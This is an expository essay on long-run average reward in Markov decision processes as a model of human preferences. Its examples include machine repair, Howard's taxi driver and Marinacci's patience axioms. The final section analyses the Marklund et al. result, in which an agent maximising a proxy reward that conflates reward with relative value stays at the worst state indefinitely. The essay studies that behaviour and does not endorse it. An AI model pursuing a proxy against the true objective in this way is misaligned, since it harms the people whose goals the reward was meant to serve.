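# Long-run average reward as a model of human preferences over policies

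## Markov decision processes and the long-run average ranking of policies

The long-run average reward of a policy is the average reward it earns per step as the number of steps grows without bound. Researchers in operations research, automatic control and reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward) use it to compare policies, such as repair schedules or rules for harvesting a fishery, for running systems that have no planned end.

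Some recent work on misaligned AI uses long-run average reward to model a person's preferences over policies. In this model, a person prefers one policy to another exactly when it earns a higher long-run average of their true reward, a function that measures how much they want each situation for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use this assumption to prove that a slightly wrong reward can lead an agent to the worst behaviour available. The assumption combines several separate claims about what people want with some mathematics that makes those claims workable.

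### The model and the ranking

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system that moves in discrete steps. At each step, the system is in one of finitely many states, and a decision-maker picks one of finitely many actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and a single table of probabilities for moving between them.

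The true reward r assigns a number to each state. Writing S<sub>t</sub> for the state at step t, Marklund and colleagues define the average reward of a policy π as

$$\bar r_\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(S_0) + r(S_1) + \cdots + r(S_{T-1})\,\big]}{T}$$

The long-run average reward of a policy is its expected total reward over T steps, divided by T, in the limit as T goes to infinity. The person prefers policy A to policy B when A has the higher average, and an optimal policy is one with the highest average.

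For example, a machine might have two states, working and broken. It earns its owner 1 per step while working and 0 while broken, and when working it breaks with probability 0.1 per step. The owner can choose a fast repair policy, which fixes a broken machine with probability 0.5 per step, or a slow one, which fixes it with probability 0.2.

Let w be the long-run share of time in the working state. Breakdowns and repairs must balance over the long run, since a machine cannot break twice without a repair in between. Breakdowns occur on a share 0.1w of all steps, and fast repairs on a share 0.5(1 − w). Setting the two equal gives w = 5/6. For slow repair, replacing 0.5 with 0.2 gives w = 2/3. Counting whole cycles gives the same results. A working spell lasts ten steps on average, and a broken spell lasts two steps under fast repair or five under slow repair, so the machine works 10 steps in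 12 or 10 steps in 15. Because a working step earns 1, these shares are also the average rewards, and an owner who fits the assumption prefers fast repair.

Fast repair presumably costs more, but a reward that depends only on the state cannot directly penalize an action, so the state has to record which crew is used. We can split "broken" into two states, one with the fast crew on site and one with the slow crew, and give the fast-crew state a reward of −c. Fast repair then has an average reward of 5/6 − c/6, which is greater than 2/3 as long as c is below 1. This common trick comes up again below because it makes the assumption more flexible than it looks.

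### Why the average settles

An average over infinitely many steps may not exist. For example, an operator could run a perfectly reliable machine for one step, idle it for two, run it for four, idle it for eight, and keep doubling. The running average would then swing forever between about one third and two thirds. This operator's choices depend on the step number, whereas a policy as defined above depends only on the state. In a finite MDP, this guarantees that the limit exists. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn et al., 2020) restates this standard result in its review of the field.

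The long-run average exists because the sequence of expected rewards at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on can always be written as the sum of two parts, a fact used by Jonsson (2020) in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*. One part repeats with a fixed period, and the other shrinks so quickly that its total over all time is finite. When the rewards are averaged over the first T steps, the shrinking part's contribution therefore goes to zero as T grows. The repeating part averages out to its mean over one period, since an unfinished last cycle adds only a bounded amount to the sum. The long-run average equals that mean. For the machine under fast repair, starting from working, the expected reward at step t is 5/6 + (1/6)(0.4)<sup>t</sup>. The repeating part is the constant 5/6, and the other part is close to zero after a handful of steps.

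The definition needs an average to handle periodic chains. Suppose the machine always breaks after one step of work and a mechanic always mends it after one step of rest. If it starts in working order, it earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The expected reward at a single step has no limit, because it depends on whether the step number is odd or even, but the average converges to 1/2. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that the powers of the transition matrix themselves converge when the chain is not periodic, and that in general only their running average is sure to converge.

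As Xu and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients*, the long-run average collapses the phases of a cycle into one number. A machine that alternates between working and idle days scores 1/2, as does one that alternates between working and idle years. The average over these states therefore can't reflect an owner's preference for one machine over the other.

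### Where the starting state matters

The limit exists from every starting state, but it need not be the same from each. Suppose a newly delivered machine passes its commissioning test and starts working with probability 0.7, and is otherwise scrapped. The working and scrapped states are absorbing, meaning that the machine never leaves them. The long-run average is 1 from the working state, 0 from the scrapped state and 0.7 from the commissioning state, although each individual machine averages either 1 or 0. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general rule. The realised average converges, with probability one, to the mean reward of whichever recurrent class the chain enters, where a recurrent class is a closed set of states that the chain keeps revisiting. The long-run average from a given start is the expectation of that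 random limit.

Marklund and colleagues handle this by making the initial state part of the MDP, so that each policy gets a single number. Other papers, such as *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), keep a separate number for each initial state. The two conventions agree when the chain has only one recurrent class, which is true of the repairable machine under either policy. If the machine starts broken, the owner loses a few steps of income, which does not affect the long-run average.

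An earlier paper, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), makes this independence from the initial state an assumption about people. It studies someone who compares finite pieces of behaviour while imagining how each would continue, and it requires that the initial state of the imagined continuation have no effect on the expected share of time spent in each state. The paper interprets this as a belief that any finite stretch of behaviour has only a passing effect on the future. That belief is reasonable for a machine that someone can always repair, but much less so for one that might end up scrapped.

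### Shares of time, and why the ranking is linear in them

The balance argument for the machine generalises. Reward depends only on the state, so the expected total over T steps is the reward of each state times the expected number of visits to it, summed over states. Dividing by T and letting T grow gives

$$\bar r_\pi = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r(s)$$

where d<sub>π</sub>(s) is the expected long-run share of time that policy π spends in state s. These shares are the expected state frequencies. They carry everything about a policy that the ranking can use. Two policies with the same frequencies tie, whatever the order in which they visit the states and whatever reward the person has.

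The average is also linear in the frequencies, so if one policy's frequencies lie halfway between those of two others, its average does too. But the average need not be linear in the policy's action probabilities. If the owner tosses a fair coin at each broken step to choose between the two crews, the fast crew completes more than half of the repairs. The chance of repair is 0.35 per step, and the machine works 7/9 of the time, about 0.778, which is slightly more than the midpoint of 0.75.

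In an extended version of their paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that the state frequencies that policies can sustain form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. Average reward is linear in these frequencies, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner. A small change in the reward usually leaves the same corner best, but past a certain threshold the best policy jumps to a different corner, possibly a distant one, and their misalignment example relies on this jump.

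Replacing r with cr + k, where c is positive, does not change the ranking. The frequencies in the formula sum to one, so each average becomes c times itself plus k. If the owner earns 100 for a working step and 40 for a broken one, the averages become 90 and 80 instead of 5/6 and 2/3. A reward of zero therefore does not represent a neutral state of affairs, and a negative average does not mean that the person would rather have done without the policy. Adding k preserves the ranking only because all policies run for the same unlimited number of steps. If some policies could end the process early, and later steps then earned nothing, a bonus of k per step would favour the policies that kept it going.

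Conversely, two rewards with the same ranking must differ only in shift and scale if the person can compare every possible mixture of states, as Marklund and colleagues note in their appendix. A single MDP may offer far fewer mixtures. If every available policy visits state A as often as state B, moving a unit of reward from A to B changes no policy's average, so even a complete ranking of the policies in one environment may not determine what the person wants.

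### Relative value and discounting

The relative value of a state, also called its bias, is the expected total by which rewards from that state onwards exceed or fall short of the long-run average. Under fast repair, a working machine starts with an expected reward 1/6 above the average, and that surplus shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each step, so it adds up to (1/6)/0.6, or about 0.28. The corresponding total from a broken start is about −1.39, so starting with a working machine rather than a broken one is worth a one-time gain of about 1.67. Dewanto and colleagues describe the expected total reward over T steps as roughly a straight line in T, with the long-run average as its slope and the relative value of the starting state as its intercept. Relative value measures how useful a state is for what comes later as well as how good it is now, and Marklund and colleagues' result concerns rewards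 that conflate it with the true reward.

Discounting weights a reward t steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is below one. With γ = 0.9, the tenth step ahead counts for about a third of the present one. Discounted totals are finite, and as γ approaches one, the discounted total from a state approaches the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus the state's relative value. For a working machine under fast repair with γ = 0.99, the exact discounted total is 83.609 and this approximation gives 83.611.

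Marklund and colleagues define relative value through this limit, for an optimal policy, and periodic chains show why discounting is needed. For the machine that earns 1, 0, 1, 0, the running total of reward minus 1/2 alternates between 0.5 and 0 and never converges, but the discounted total converges to 1/4 as γ approaches one. In a cycle like this, the relative value reflects only where in the cycle the count began. Xu and Aggarwal observe that it does not measure a gain or loss from starting up, since the chain is in its permanent regime from the first step.

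### Three claims in one assumption

A person who ranks policies by the long-run average of r is committed to three things, though one can hold any of them without the others.

One assumption is that a single reward function r on states, fixed for all time, captures what the person wants at each moment, so how good a step is depends only on the state at that step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what conditions a preference must satisfy for a reward of roughly this kind to exist. They start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which yield a utility for each whole history of events. Such a utility can always be turned into a reward by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step brings, but that reward may depend on the entire past. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a further axiom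 about time. The undiscounted form of this axiom requires that, given two histories that each happen with probability one half, the person does not care which one has an extra event put in front of it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a similar conclusion with an additivity axiom. They find that without it, a plain sum of rewards may not be enough to represent the preference, which may also need multipliers that scale later rewards up or down.

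How demanding this requirement is depends heavily on what counts as a state. The repair bill looked like an exception until the state included the choice of crew, and Bowling and colleagues also expand the state to accommodate some preferences that break their axiom. If the state could contain the whole history, the claim would be nearly empty. But the guarantee that the average exists relied on finitely many states, and a finite set of states can hold only so much of an ever-growing past.

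The assumption also commits the person to taking expectations over chance. This depends mainly on the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If the owner prefers fast repair to slow, she must still prefer it when a coin toss first decides whether the factory closes, with the closure the same in both cases. If her preferences also cover every pair of options, contain no cycles and have no infinitely large gaps, then the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted mean of the values of its outcomes. For the machine awaiting its commissioning test, a 0.7 chance of working for ever therefore ranks equal to a certain 0.7 per step for ever, although many sensible people would not be indifferent between the two.

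None of the axioms so far implies averaging over unlimited time. Bowling and colleagues' theorem is about finite histories. To rank policies that never stop, they add the assumption that a person prefers a policy if, from some horizon onwards, its results are always at least as good, and they call this "just one simple way of handling infinite sequences". A strictly higher average does imply a lead of that sort in expected total reward. For example, fast repair gains about a sixth of a unit on slow repair per step, for ever. But any advantage confined to finitely many steps, however large, shrinks to zero when divided by T as T grows, which is why Jonsson calls the average reward criterion the one "most easily criticized". Marklund and Van Roy had avoided this problem in 2024 by using relative value to break ties between equal averages, but the later definition has no tie-breaker.

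Ranking policies by long-run average reward assumes a fixed reward, an expectation over outcomes, and an average over unlimited time. People who discount the future reject only the last assumption, while those who care about the worst case reject the expectation. It helps to know which assumption an objection concerns, because changing one seldom helps with a problem in another.

None of this is evidence that people have such preferences. Marklund and Van Roy say they could have derived the existence of a reward from more basic axioms, but chose to assert it as an axiom so they could concentrate on other things. Bowling and colleagues consider the psychological findings that people violate the classical axioms. They answer that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so irrational behaviour does not show that the goal is irrational. That seems fair,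 but it means that r describes the goals of a somewhat idealised person, and someone has to explain how the actual person's wishes relate to r.

### The human's yardstick and the agent's objective

The long-run average of r represents the person's preferences over policies, but a machine-learning agent may maximise something else. It usually works from a proxy reward, an estimate of r that someone wrote down or a program learned from data. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that picks the policy with the highest long-run average proxy reward. They then judge that policy by its long-run average true reward.

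In the machine example, suppose the agent's designer wants to encourage maintenance and writes a proxy that gives 1 for each working step and 2 for each step with a repair under way. Fast repair averages 7/6 on the proxy and slow repair averages 4/3. The agent chooses slow repair, which maximizes the proxy, and the owner gets 2/3 instead of the 5/6 she would get from fast repair.

Bowling and colleagues draw a related distinction between "subjective goals", where the agent doing the maximising also holds the preferences, and "objective goals", where the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe things that the agent does not. Neither the designer's objective nor the agent's has to be a long-run average for the two to be separate. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) score a policy by its average reward and treat the agent's design separately, so an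 agent whose algorithm discounts the future can still be evaluated without discounting. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) separate the two roles without using a long-run average. The agent maximises the expected value of a proxy, and the designer's true reward over outcomes determines how good the result is.

A proof that uses the average in both roles can therefore be criticised on two grounds. If people do not rank policies by long-run averages, a disaster by the theorem's definition may not be one for them. Also, if trained systems do not maximise long-run averages of their proxies, they may never choose the policy described in the theorem, even if everyone agrees that it would be terrible.

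## Howard's taxi driver: the case for ranking by the long-run average

Ranking policies by their long-run average looks most natural when someone does the same kind of work repeatedly with no foreseeable end. The standard example is a taxi driver from Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), which also set out policy iteration, a method for finding the policy with the highest average. The driver both holds the preferences and picks the policy, so the average is used to compare policies and is also what the driver tries to maximize.

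### The driver's choices

The driver works in three towns, A, B and C. After each trip he can cruise the streets, wait at a cab stand or, except in town B, pull over and wait for a radio call. His town and his choice determine the probability of each destination for the next trip and what that trip pays after expenses. *Markov Decision Processes with Policy Constraints* (Nafeh, 1976) reprints the figures below, which show each payoff in brackets after its probability.

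| Town | Choice | Trip to A | Trip to B | Trip to C | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cruise | 1/2 (10) | 1/4 (4) | 1/4 (8) | 8 |
| A | Stand | 1/16 (8) | 3/4 (2) | 3/16 (4) | 2.75 |
| A | Radio | 1/4 (4) | 1/8 (6) | 5/8 (4) | 4.25 |
| B | Cruise | 1/2 (14) | 0 | 1/2 (18) | 16 |
| B | Stand | 1/16 (8) | 7/8 (16) | 1/16 (8) | 15 |
| C | Cruise | 1/4 (10) | 1/4 (2) | 1/2 (8) | 7 |
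| C | Stand | 1/8 (6) | 3/4 (4) | 1/8 (2) | 4 |
| C | Radio | 3/4 (4) | 1/16 (0) | 3/16 (8) | 4.5 |

These payoffs are assigned to trips, but the true reward is defined on states. To handle this, the state can record the driver's choice as well as his town, as in the repair-crew example.

In every town, cruising has the highest expected payoff for the next trip. But trips from the stands mostly take the driver to town B, where expected payoffs are highest.

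### Policy iteration

There are 18 policies that make one fixed choice in each town. We could work out the long-run average of every one, but the number of policies multiplies with each town added. Policy iteration avoids having to evaluate them all by alternating between two steps.

The first step evaluates the current policy. It finds the average g and a relative value v for each town by solving

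$$g + v_i = q_i + \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is the expected payoff of the next trip from town i and p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the trip ends in town j. The equations determine only the differences between towns, so we can set the value of C to zero. The second step goes through the towns one at a time and picks the choice with the highest score, meaning its expected payoff plus the expected relative value of the destination.

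Suppose the driver starts by cruising everywhere. He then begins 40% of his trips in A, 20% in B and 40% in C, and averages 9.20 per trip. Relative to C, the value of being in A is 1.33 and the value of being in B is 7.47. In B, cruising scores 16.67 and the stand scores 21.62, because a driver at the stand will probably still be in B after the next trip. The stand also scores higher in C, by 9.77 to 9.20, but cruising scores higher in A, by 10.53 to 8.43.

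The new policy is to cruise in A and use the stands in B and C. It averages 434/33, or about 13.15. The driver now starts 26 of every 33 trips in B, and B's relative value has risen to 12.85. That increase changes the choice in A, where the stand now scores 12.14 and cruising 9.27, even though the stand lowers the expected payoff of the next trip from 8 to 2.75.

Using the stand everywhere averages 13.34, and six in seven trips start from B. Another round doesn't change the policy, so the method stops. Bricker (2001), in *MDP*, reaches the same policy by linear programming.

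The average cannot fall from one round to the next, because the gain equals the sum of the improvements in each town's score, weighted by how often the new policy visits that town. In the first round, the score improved by 4.95 in B and 0.57 in C, and 4.95 × 26/33 + 0.57 × 3/33 is about 3.95, which is the rise from 9.20 to 13.15. The same formula shows that the stopping point is optimal, because if no choice scores higher in any town, no other policy can have a higher average. Theorists still study how many rounds the method can take, for example in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025).

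The taxi driver is invented, but the method came from a real problem. Howard (2002) recalls using a model with about 50 states and one transition per season to work out which Sears, Roebuck customers should get a catalogue. He solved the problem for both the long-run average and the discounted present value. The model predicted a rise in profit of a few percent, worth several million dollars a year, and he reports that results from the full customer list closely matched its predictions. Sears presumably wanted the extra profit, so this is decent evidence that the approach can serve a real objective. It's less useful for choosing between the average and discounting, since Howard used both.

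### Why the average suits this driver

All 18 policies keep the driver circulating among the towns, so his long-run average doesn't depend on where he starts. Under the best policy, starting in B instead of C is worth a one-time 12.66. Ranking by the long-run average ignores this sum, but that's hard to object to here because it's less than he earns on an average trip.

Assuming an infinite horizon does little harm in this example, although real shifts end and Bricker calls the assumption problematic here. If the driver knows exactly how many trips are left in his shift, working backwards from the last one shows that he should use the stands everywhere until only two remain. With two trips left he should cruise if he is in A, and on the last trip he should cruise wherever he is.

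Discounting also changes little unless it is severe. Using the stands everywhere is the best policy for any discount factor above about 0.79 per trip. With the trip times Bricker adds to the example, five trips take about three hours, so a driver with a factor of 0.79 would value a dollar three hours from now at about 31 cents, which is unreasonably steep discounting for planning a working day.

This is an instance of a general result. In any finite MDP, some policy is optimal from every state for all discount factors close enough to one, and this policy also maximises the average. It is called Blackwell-optimal after David Blackwell, whose *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) handled the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones. How close the factor must be to one depends on the MDP. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization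 Problem*, point out that a learning agent doesn't know this threshold in advance, and that most algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches one. With a factor of 0.99, the driver's discounted totals are all about 1,300, while the differences between towns that should guide his choices are about 1% of that. An agent that maximises the average has no discount factor to set. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) also finds discounting problematic in environments that have no natural discounting.

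The taxi problem is a good case for using the long-run average, but a weak test of whether anyone actually ranks policies that way. A driver who discounts future earnings only slightly, or one who knows when the shift will end, would act almost exactly like a driver who maximizes the average.

When every period gets equal weight, the ranking of policies can depend on what counts as a period. The driver's average is per trip, and trips differ in length. With Bricker's waiting and travel times included, the stand-everywhere policy earns 35.83 cents a minute, while cruising in A and using the stands elsewhere earns 35.94. If the driver cares about money per hour, the per-trip average is a slightly wrong proxy for what he wants. The loss is only 0.11 cents a minute, but it comes entirely from treating each trip as one period.

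### Discounted value, averaged over a policy's own states

One identity seems to make the choice between averaging and discounting unnecessary. Naik and colleagues credit it to earlier work, including Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Write v<sub>π</sub>(s) for the discounted total from state s under policy π. It equals the reward now plus γ times the expected discounted total from the next state. Now average both sides over the policy's own long-run state frequencies d<sub>π</sub>. The reward term becomes the average reward. One more step of the chain leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the average over next states is the same as the average over current ones. Calling that average V, we get V = r̄<sub>π</sub> + γV, and therefore

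$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi(s) = \frac{\bar r_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

We can check this with Bricker's figures for a discount factor of 5/6. Under the stand-everywhere policy, the discounted totals are 68.37 starting from A, 81.91 from B and 69.56 from C. Weighted by how often the driver is in each town, they average 80.07, which is six times 13.34. If the driver cruises in A instead, the weighted average is 78.91, or six times 13.15.

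Because 1 − γ is the same for every policy, the left-hand side ranks policies exactly as the average does, for any discount factor. Naik and colleagues add that the same is true for any fixed weights on future steps, as long as the weights have a finite sum. This excludes hyperbolic discounting, whose weights have an infinite sum.

Discounting and averaging can rank the same policies differently. Naik and colleagues give an example with a single choice between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose each option returns to the choice after five steps, with the 1 arriving on the first step and the 2 on the fifth. The average rewards per step are then 0.2 and 0.4, so averaging favors the larger reward. A discounter at the choice prefers the smaller reward whenever the discount factor γ is below about 0.84. With γ = 0.5, always taking the smaller reward is worth 1.03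 at that point, and always taking the larger one is worth only 0.13.

The identity still holds. Averaged over the five positions in each loop, the discounted totals are 0.4 and 0.8. Someone going round the second loop spends most of her time closer to the reward than she was when she chose, and the average includes those positions. A discounter making a decision evaluates both options from where she is now, whereas the identity uses an average over the positions where each policy tends to put her.

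The identity does offer a modest argument for ranking policies by their long-run average reward. If we judge a policy by how good the future looks at a typical moment of living under it, the average gives the right ranking, however impatient the person is. But this argument only applies if someone wants to judge policies that way, and an impatient person choosing today may not want to.

### When some policies are unavailable

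Naik and colleagues object to discounting for a different reason. In the usual definition, one policy is better than another only if its discounted total is at least as high from every state. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way, because each does better from some states. This doesn't matter if the agent can choose freely in each state, since one policy is then best from every state. But a large system can't store a separate choice for every state. It uses a compressed representation, such as a neural network, which links its choices in different states and may be unable to represent the policy that is best everywhere. There may then be no best policy among those it can represent. The average gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can always be compared.

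Nafeh's version of the taxi problem shows how this happens. A drivers' union owns the stands in A and B and the radio service in A. Non-members can't use them and have to cruise in both towns. Members have to use the union's facilities in both towns but may use only one of the two stands, so they use the radio in A and the stand in B. Everyone chooses freely in C. The best policy averages 12.77 for a member and 9.37 for a non-member, so the driver should join.

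With a discount factor of 0.5, the comparison depends on the town. These are the discounted totals for the best member policy (radio in A, stands in B and C) and for a non-member who cruises everywhere:

| Starting town | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.75 | 17.46 |
| B | 28.29 | 24.44 |
| C | 16.43 | 16.32 |

No permitted policy is best from all three towns. The trouble goes away with milder discounting, though. At 0.8, the member's policy wins everywhere.

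Fixing a probability for each starting state and ranking policies by their expected discounted total restores a complete order. If the driver is equally likely to start in each town, staying out of the union gives the higher total, 19.41 against 19.16. If he starts in B, joining gives the higher total. The claim in the paper's title is therefore too strong, since discounting with fixed starting probabilities is a valid optimisation problem.

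Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that it gives too much importance to the early part of a life that never ends, and that the agent may never see its starting states again. As an argument about what a person should prefer, this answer comes close to assuming its conclusion, because discounting means caring more about the early part. A person's starting state is her present one, and she may well care about it even if she'll never return to it.

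A better version of the objection is that a discounting driver can regret his policy when he reaches another town. A driver who starts in A and discounts at 0.5 stays out of the union. When he reaches B, he wishes he had joined, even with the same discount factor. The union rules stop him from making the best choice separately in each town, so the best policy from A is no longer the best from B. A driver who ranks policies by their long-run average never has that regret in this problem, because his ranking is the same from every town. This is an attraction of averaging, but it depends on every policy mixing. For the machine that might be scrapped after its commissioning test, the average also depends on the starting state, so it needs a starting distribution just as discounting does.

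Most of this argument is about what an agent should maximise. A network can't represent every policy, and algorithms become unstable at high discount factors. These are reasons to build agents around the average, but they aren't evidence of what the people who use those agents want.

### Axioms for complete patience

We have to look to economics for a defence of the average as a preference. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, Marinacci (1998) asks what someone must believe about time to rank endless streams of payoffs by their long-run average. He has in mind a planner dividing resources among generations, or players in a game that goes on indefinitely.

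Marinacci starts with six fairly standard axioms. Preferences are complete and transitive, respond to improvements in every period, have no jumps, and do not rank all streams equally. The other two axioms concern mixtures. Mixing two streams with the same constant stream never reverses the preference between them, and a mixture of two equally good streams is at least as good as either. Someone whose preferences satisfy all six behaves as if she had a set of possible weightings of the periods and judged each stream by the weighting least favourable to it.

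The decisive addition is time invariance, which requires her to be indifferent between a stream and the same stream with its first k periods removed, for any k. Marinacci's formal axiom is a slightly stronger version stated in terms of mixtures.

Marinacci also needs an axiom of patience. Over a finite number of periods, patience means being indifferent to the order of payoffs. With infinitely many periods, indifference to every reordering is too demanding, because a driver would then have to rank a good day every second day and a good day every fourth day equally. Both streams contain infinitely many good days and infinitely many bad ones, so some reordering turns the first into the second. He therefore requires indifference only to reorderings that preserve the long-run frequency of each payoff level. With this axiom and a technical condition, the preference ranks streams by their long-run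 average whenever that average exists.

An exponential discounter satisfies the first six axioms, with a single weighting that gives each later period less weight. She rejects time invariance, because deleting a good first period makes a stream worse for her. She also rejects the patience axiom, because if the first date is odd, she prefers good days on odd dates to good days on even ones.

For policies in a finite MDP, only time invariance really matters. Marinacci shows that the first six axioms and his version of time invariance already give the long-run average when the running averages converge equally fast wherever in the stream we start counting. The running averages of a fixed policy's expected rewards always do, because those rewards consist of a repeating part and a part with a finite total. So for these policies, an averager and a discounter disagree only about whether the first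 k periods can count for nothing, no matter how large k is.

Neither the ordinary requirements of rationality nor the axiom about time that Bowling and colleagues add to them settles that question. The axiom's general form contains a discount factor as a free parameter, so either kind of person can satisfy it. Discounting also has its own axiomatic foundations, and *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2026) gives a recent set. The taxi driver gives up little by accepting time invariance, since the most he could gain or lose from his starting town under the best policy is about 13.83, roughly the takings of one trip.

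## A three-state example where a slightly wrong reward gives the worst outcome

The taxi driver maximises his own earnings, so the reward he pursues is also the reward he wants. Marklund and colleagues study an agent whose proxy reward is wrong because it also rewards things that people want only as means. Van Roy uses chess to explain the distinction in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025). A player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win. A program that earned points for every move on which its queen survived would be treating a means as an end.

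Marklund and colleagues built a very small MDP in which this does a lot of harm. The harm isn't obvious in advance, because the agent earns extra reward for being in states that people like to see it in, so it might simply learn to do what they would have done.

### The three states

The agent starts in a common state, where the true reward is 0. From there it can reach an instrumental goal, with a reward of −1, and then a terminal goal, with a large reward M. In each state it chooses to move or to stay, and staying always works in the common state and at the instrumental goal. Moving out of the common state succeeds with a small probability ε per step, while moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, the agent returns to the common state after one step, whichever action it chooses.

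Applying for research grants is roughly like this example. Applicants wait a long time for a call for proposals, write a tedious application, receive a large payment, and then wait again. Staying at the instrumental goal is like polishing the application for ever and never submitting it.

The paper's diagrams use M = 20 and ε = 1/15. With these values, an agent that always moves waits an average of 15 steps in the common state, then spends one step at each goal. Its expected state frequencies are therefore 15/17, 1/17 and 1/17. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps on average, so its long-run average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12, which is the highest of any policy. Staying in the common state forever averages 0. Going to the instrumental goal and staying there averages −1, the lowest possible because no state has a lower reward. Marklund and colleagues call a policy with this average severely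 misaligned.

Under the best policy, the average reward is 19/17 per step. An agent at the instrumental goal has skipped an average wait of 15 steps, so that state's relative value exceeds the common state's by 15 × 19/17, or about 16.8. An agent at the terminal goal earns 20 instead of the average 19/17 and then returns to the common state, so the terminal goal's relative value exceeds the common state's by 20 − 19/17, or about 18.9. The instrumental goal therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the highest relative value.

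### Conflation and its degree

Write V(s) for the relative value of state s under the best policy. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V(s)$$

for every state s. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy ranks policies as if relative value were the reward. The constants c and k are there because scaling or shifting a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies. The definition also requires that V is not itself just a scaled and shifted copy of r. If the next state never depended on the present one, for instance, relative value and reward would differ only by a constant, and confusing them would do no damage.

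In the example, we can set c = 1 and shift the proxy so that the common state gets 0. The instrumental goal then gets −1 + 17.76β and the terminal goal gets 20 − 1.12β. The table shows what an agent does when it maximises the long-run average of this proxy.

| Degree β | Proxy at instrumental goal | Proxy at terminal goal | Average proxy if always moving | Average proxy if staying at instrumental goal | True average of the agent's choice |
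|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 20.00 | 1.12 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 19.94 | 1.17 | −0.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The agent does exactly what the person wants up to a degree of about 0.13, beyond which it switches directly to the worst thing it can do.

If an agent at the instrumental goal moves on, it spends one step at the terminal goal and an average of 15 steps in the common state before it returns, so it earns only one terminal reward in those 16 steps. If it stays for 16 steps instead, it earns 16 instrumental rewards. Staying is therefore better on the proxy when 16(−1 + 17.76β) > 20 − 1.12β, which means when β is above the switching point of about 0.126.

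The same comparison applies to the illustration that Marklund and colleagues give before their theorem. Their proxy equals the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20, and they say that for small ε and large M the agent will stay there. Staying gives a higher average than moving when (1 + 1/ε) × M/20 is more than M, where 1/ε is the average wait in the common state. That requires ε below 1/19, however large M is. With the diagrams' value of 1/15, the agent would keep moving, because always moving averages 21/17 on this proxy and staying averages only 1.

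The switching point can be much lower than 0.13. With M = 1000 and ε = 0.001, the best policy averages about 0.997, and the instrumental goal is worth about 997 more than the common state. The agent then gets stuck when β is above 0.002. At β = 0.002, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is about +1 while the true reward is −1, an error of 2 on a scale that runs to 1000.

The switching point is very small only when M is very large and ε is very small. The proxy reward at the instrumental goal is roughly βM − 1, and the agent stays there only if this exceeds roughly εM, so the switching point for β is close to ε + 1/M. Raising M to 1000 while leaving ε at 1/15 only lowers it to 0.072. Lowering ε to 0.001 while leaving M at 20 lowers it to 0.051.

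### The theorem

Theorem 1 generalises these calculations within the three-state example. It assumes that the proxy conflates reward and value to at least a fixed degree β<sub>*</sub> > 0 for every M and ε. However small β<sub>*</sub> is, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the long-run average of the proxy has a true average of −1.

For any degree of conflation, however slight, there is an environment extreme enough for that degree to lead to the worst outcome. The theorem doesn't imply that slight conflation leads to the worst outcome in a given environment. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, for example, a degree of 0.1 does the person no harm.

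Marklund and colleagues assume in their proof, given in the paper's extended version, that ε is below β<sub>*</sub>/3 and M is above 9/β<sub>*</sub>². For a degree of 0.1, this means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since with M = 900 and ε = 1/30 the agent already gets stuck at a degree of about 0.036.

I would be careful with the word "slight", though, because the degree of conflation depends on the length of a step. Reward is an amount per step, while relative value is a total over many steps. If we model the same situation with steps a tenth as long, the reward per step also falls to a tenth, but relative values stay roughly the same. The same proxy then has about a tenth of the degree of conflation, at least when the degree is small. The taxi driver's trips of unequal length raise a similar problem. The dependence on step length doesn't affect the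 theorem, but we can tell little from a figure like 0.002 about how bad a mistake is until we know the time step.

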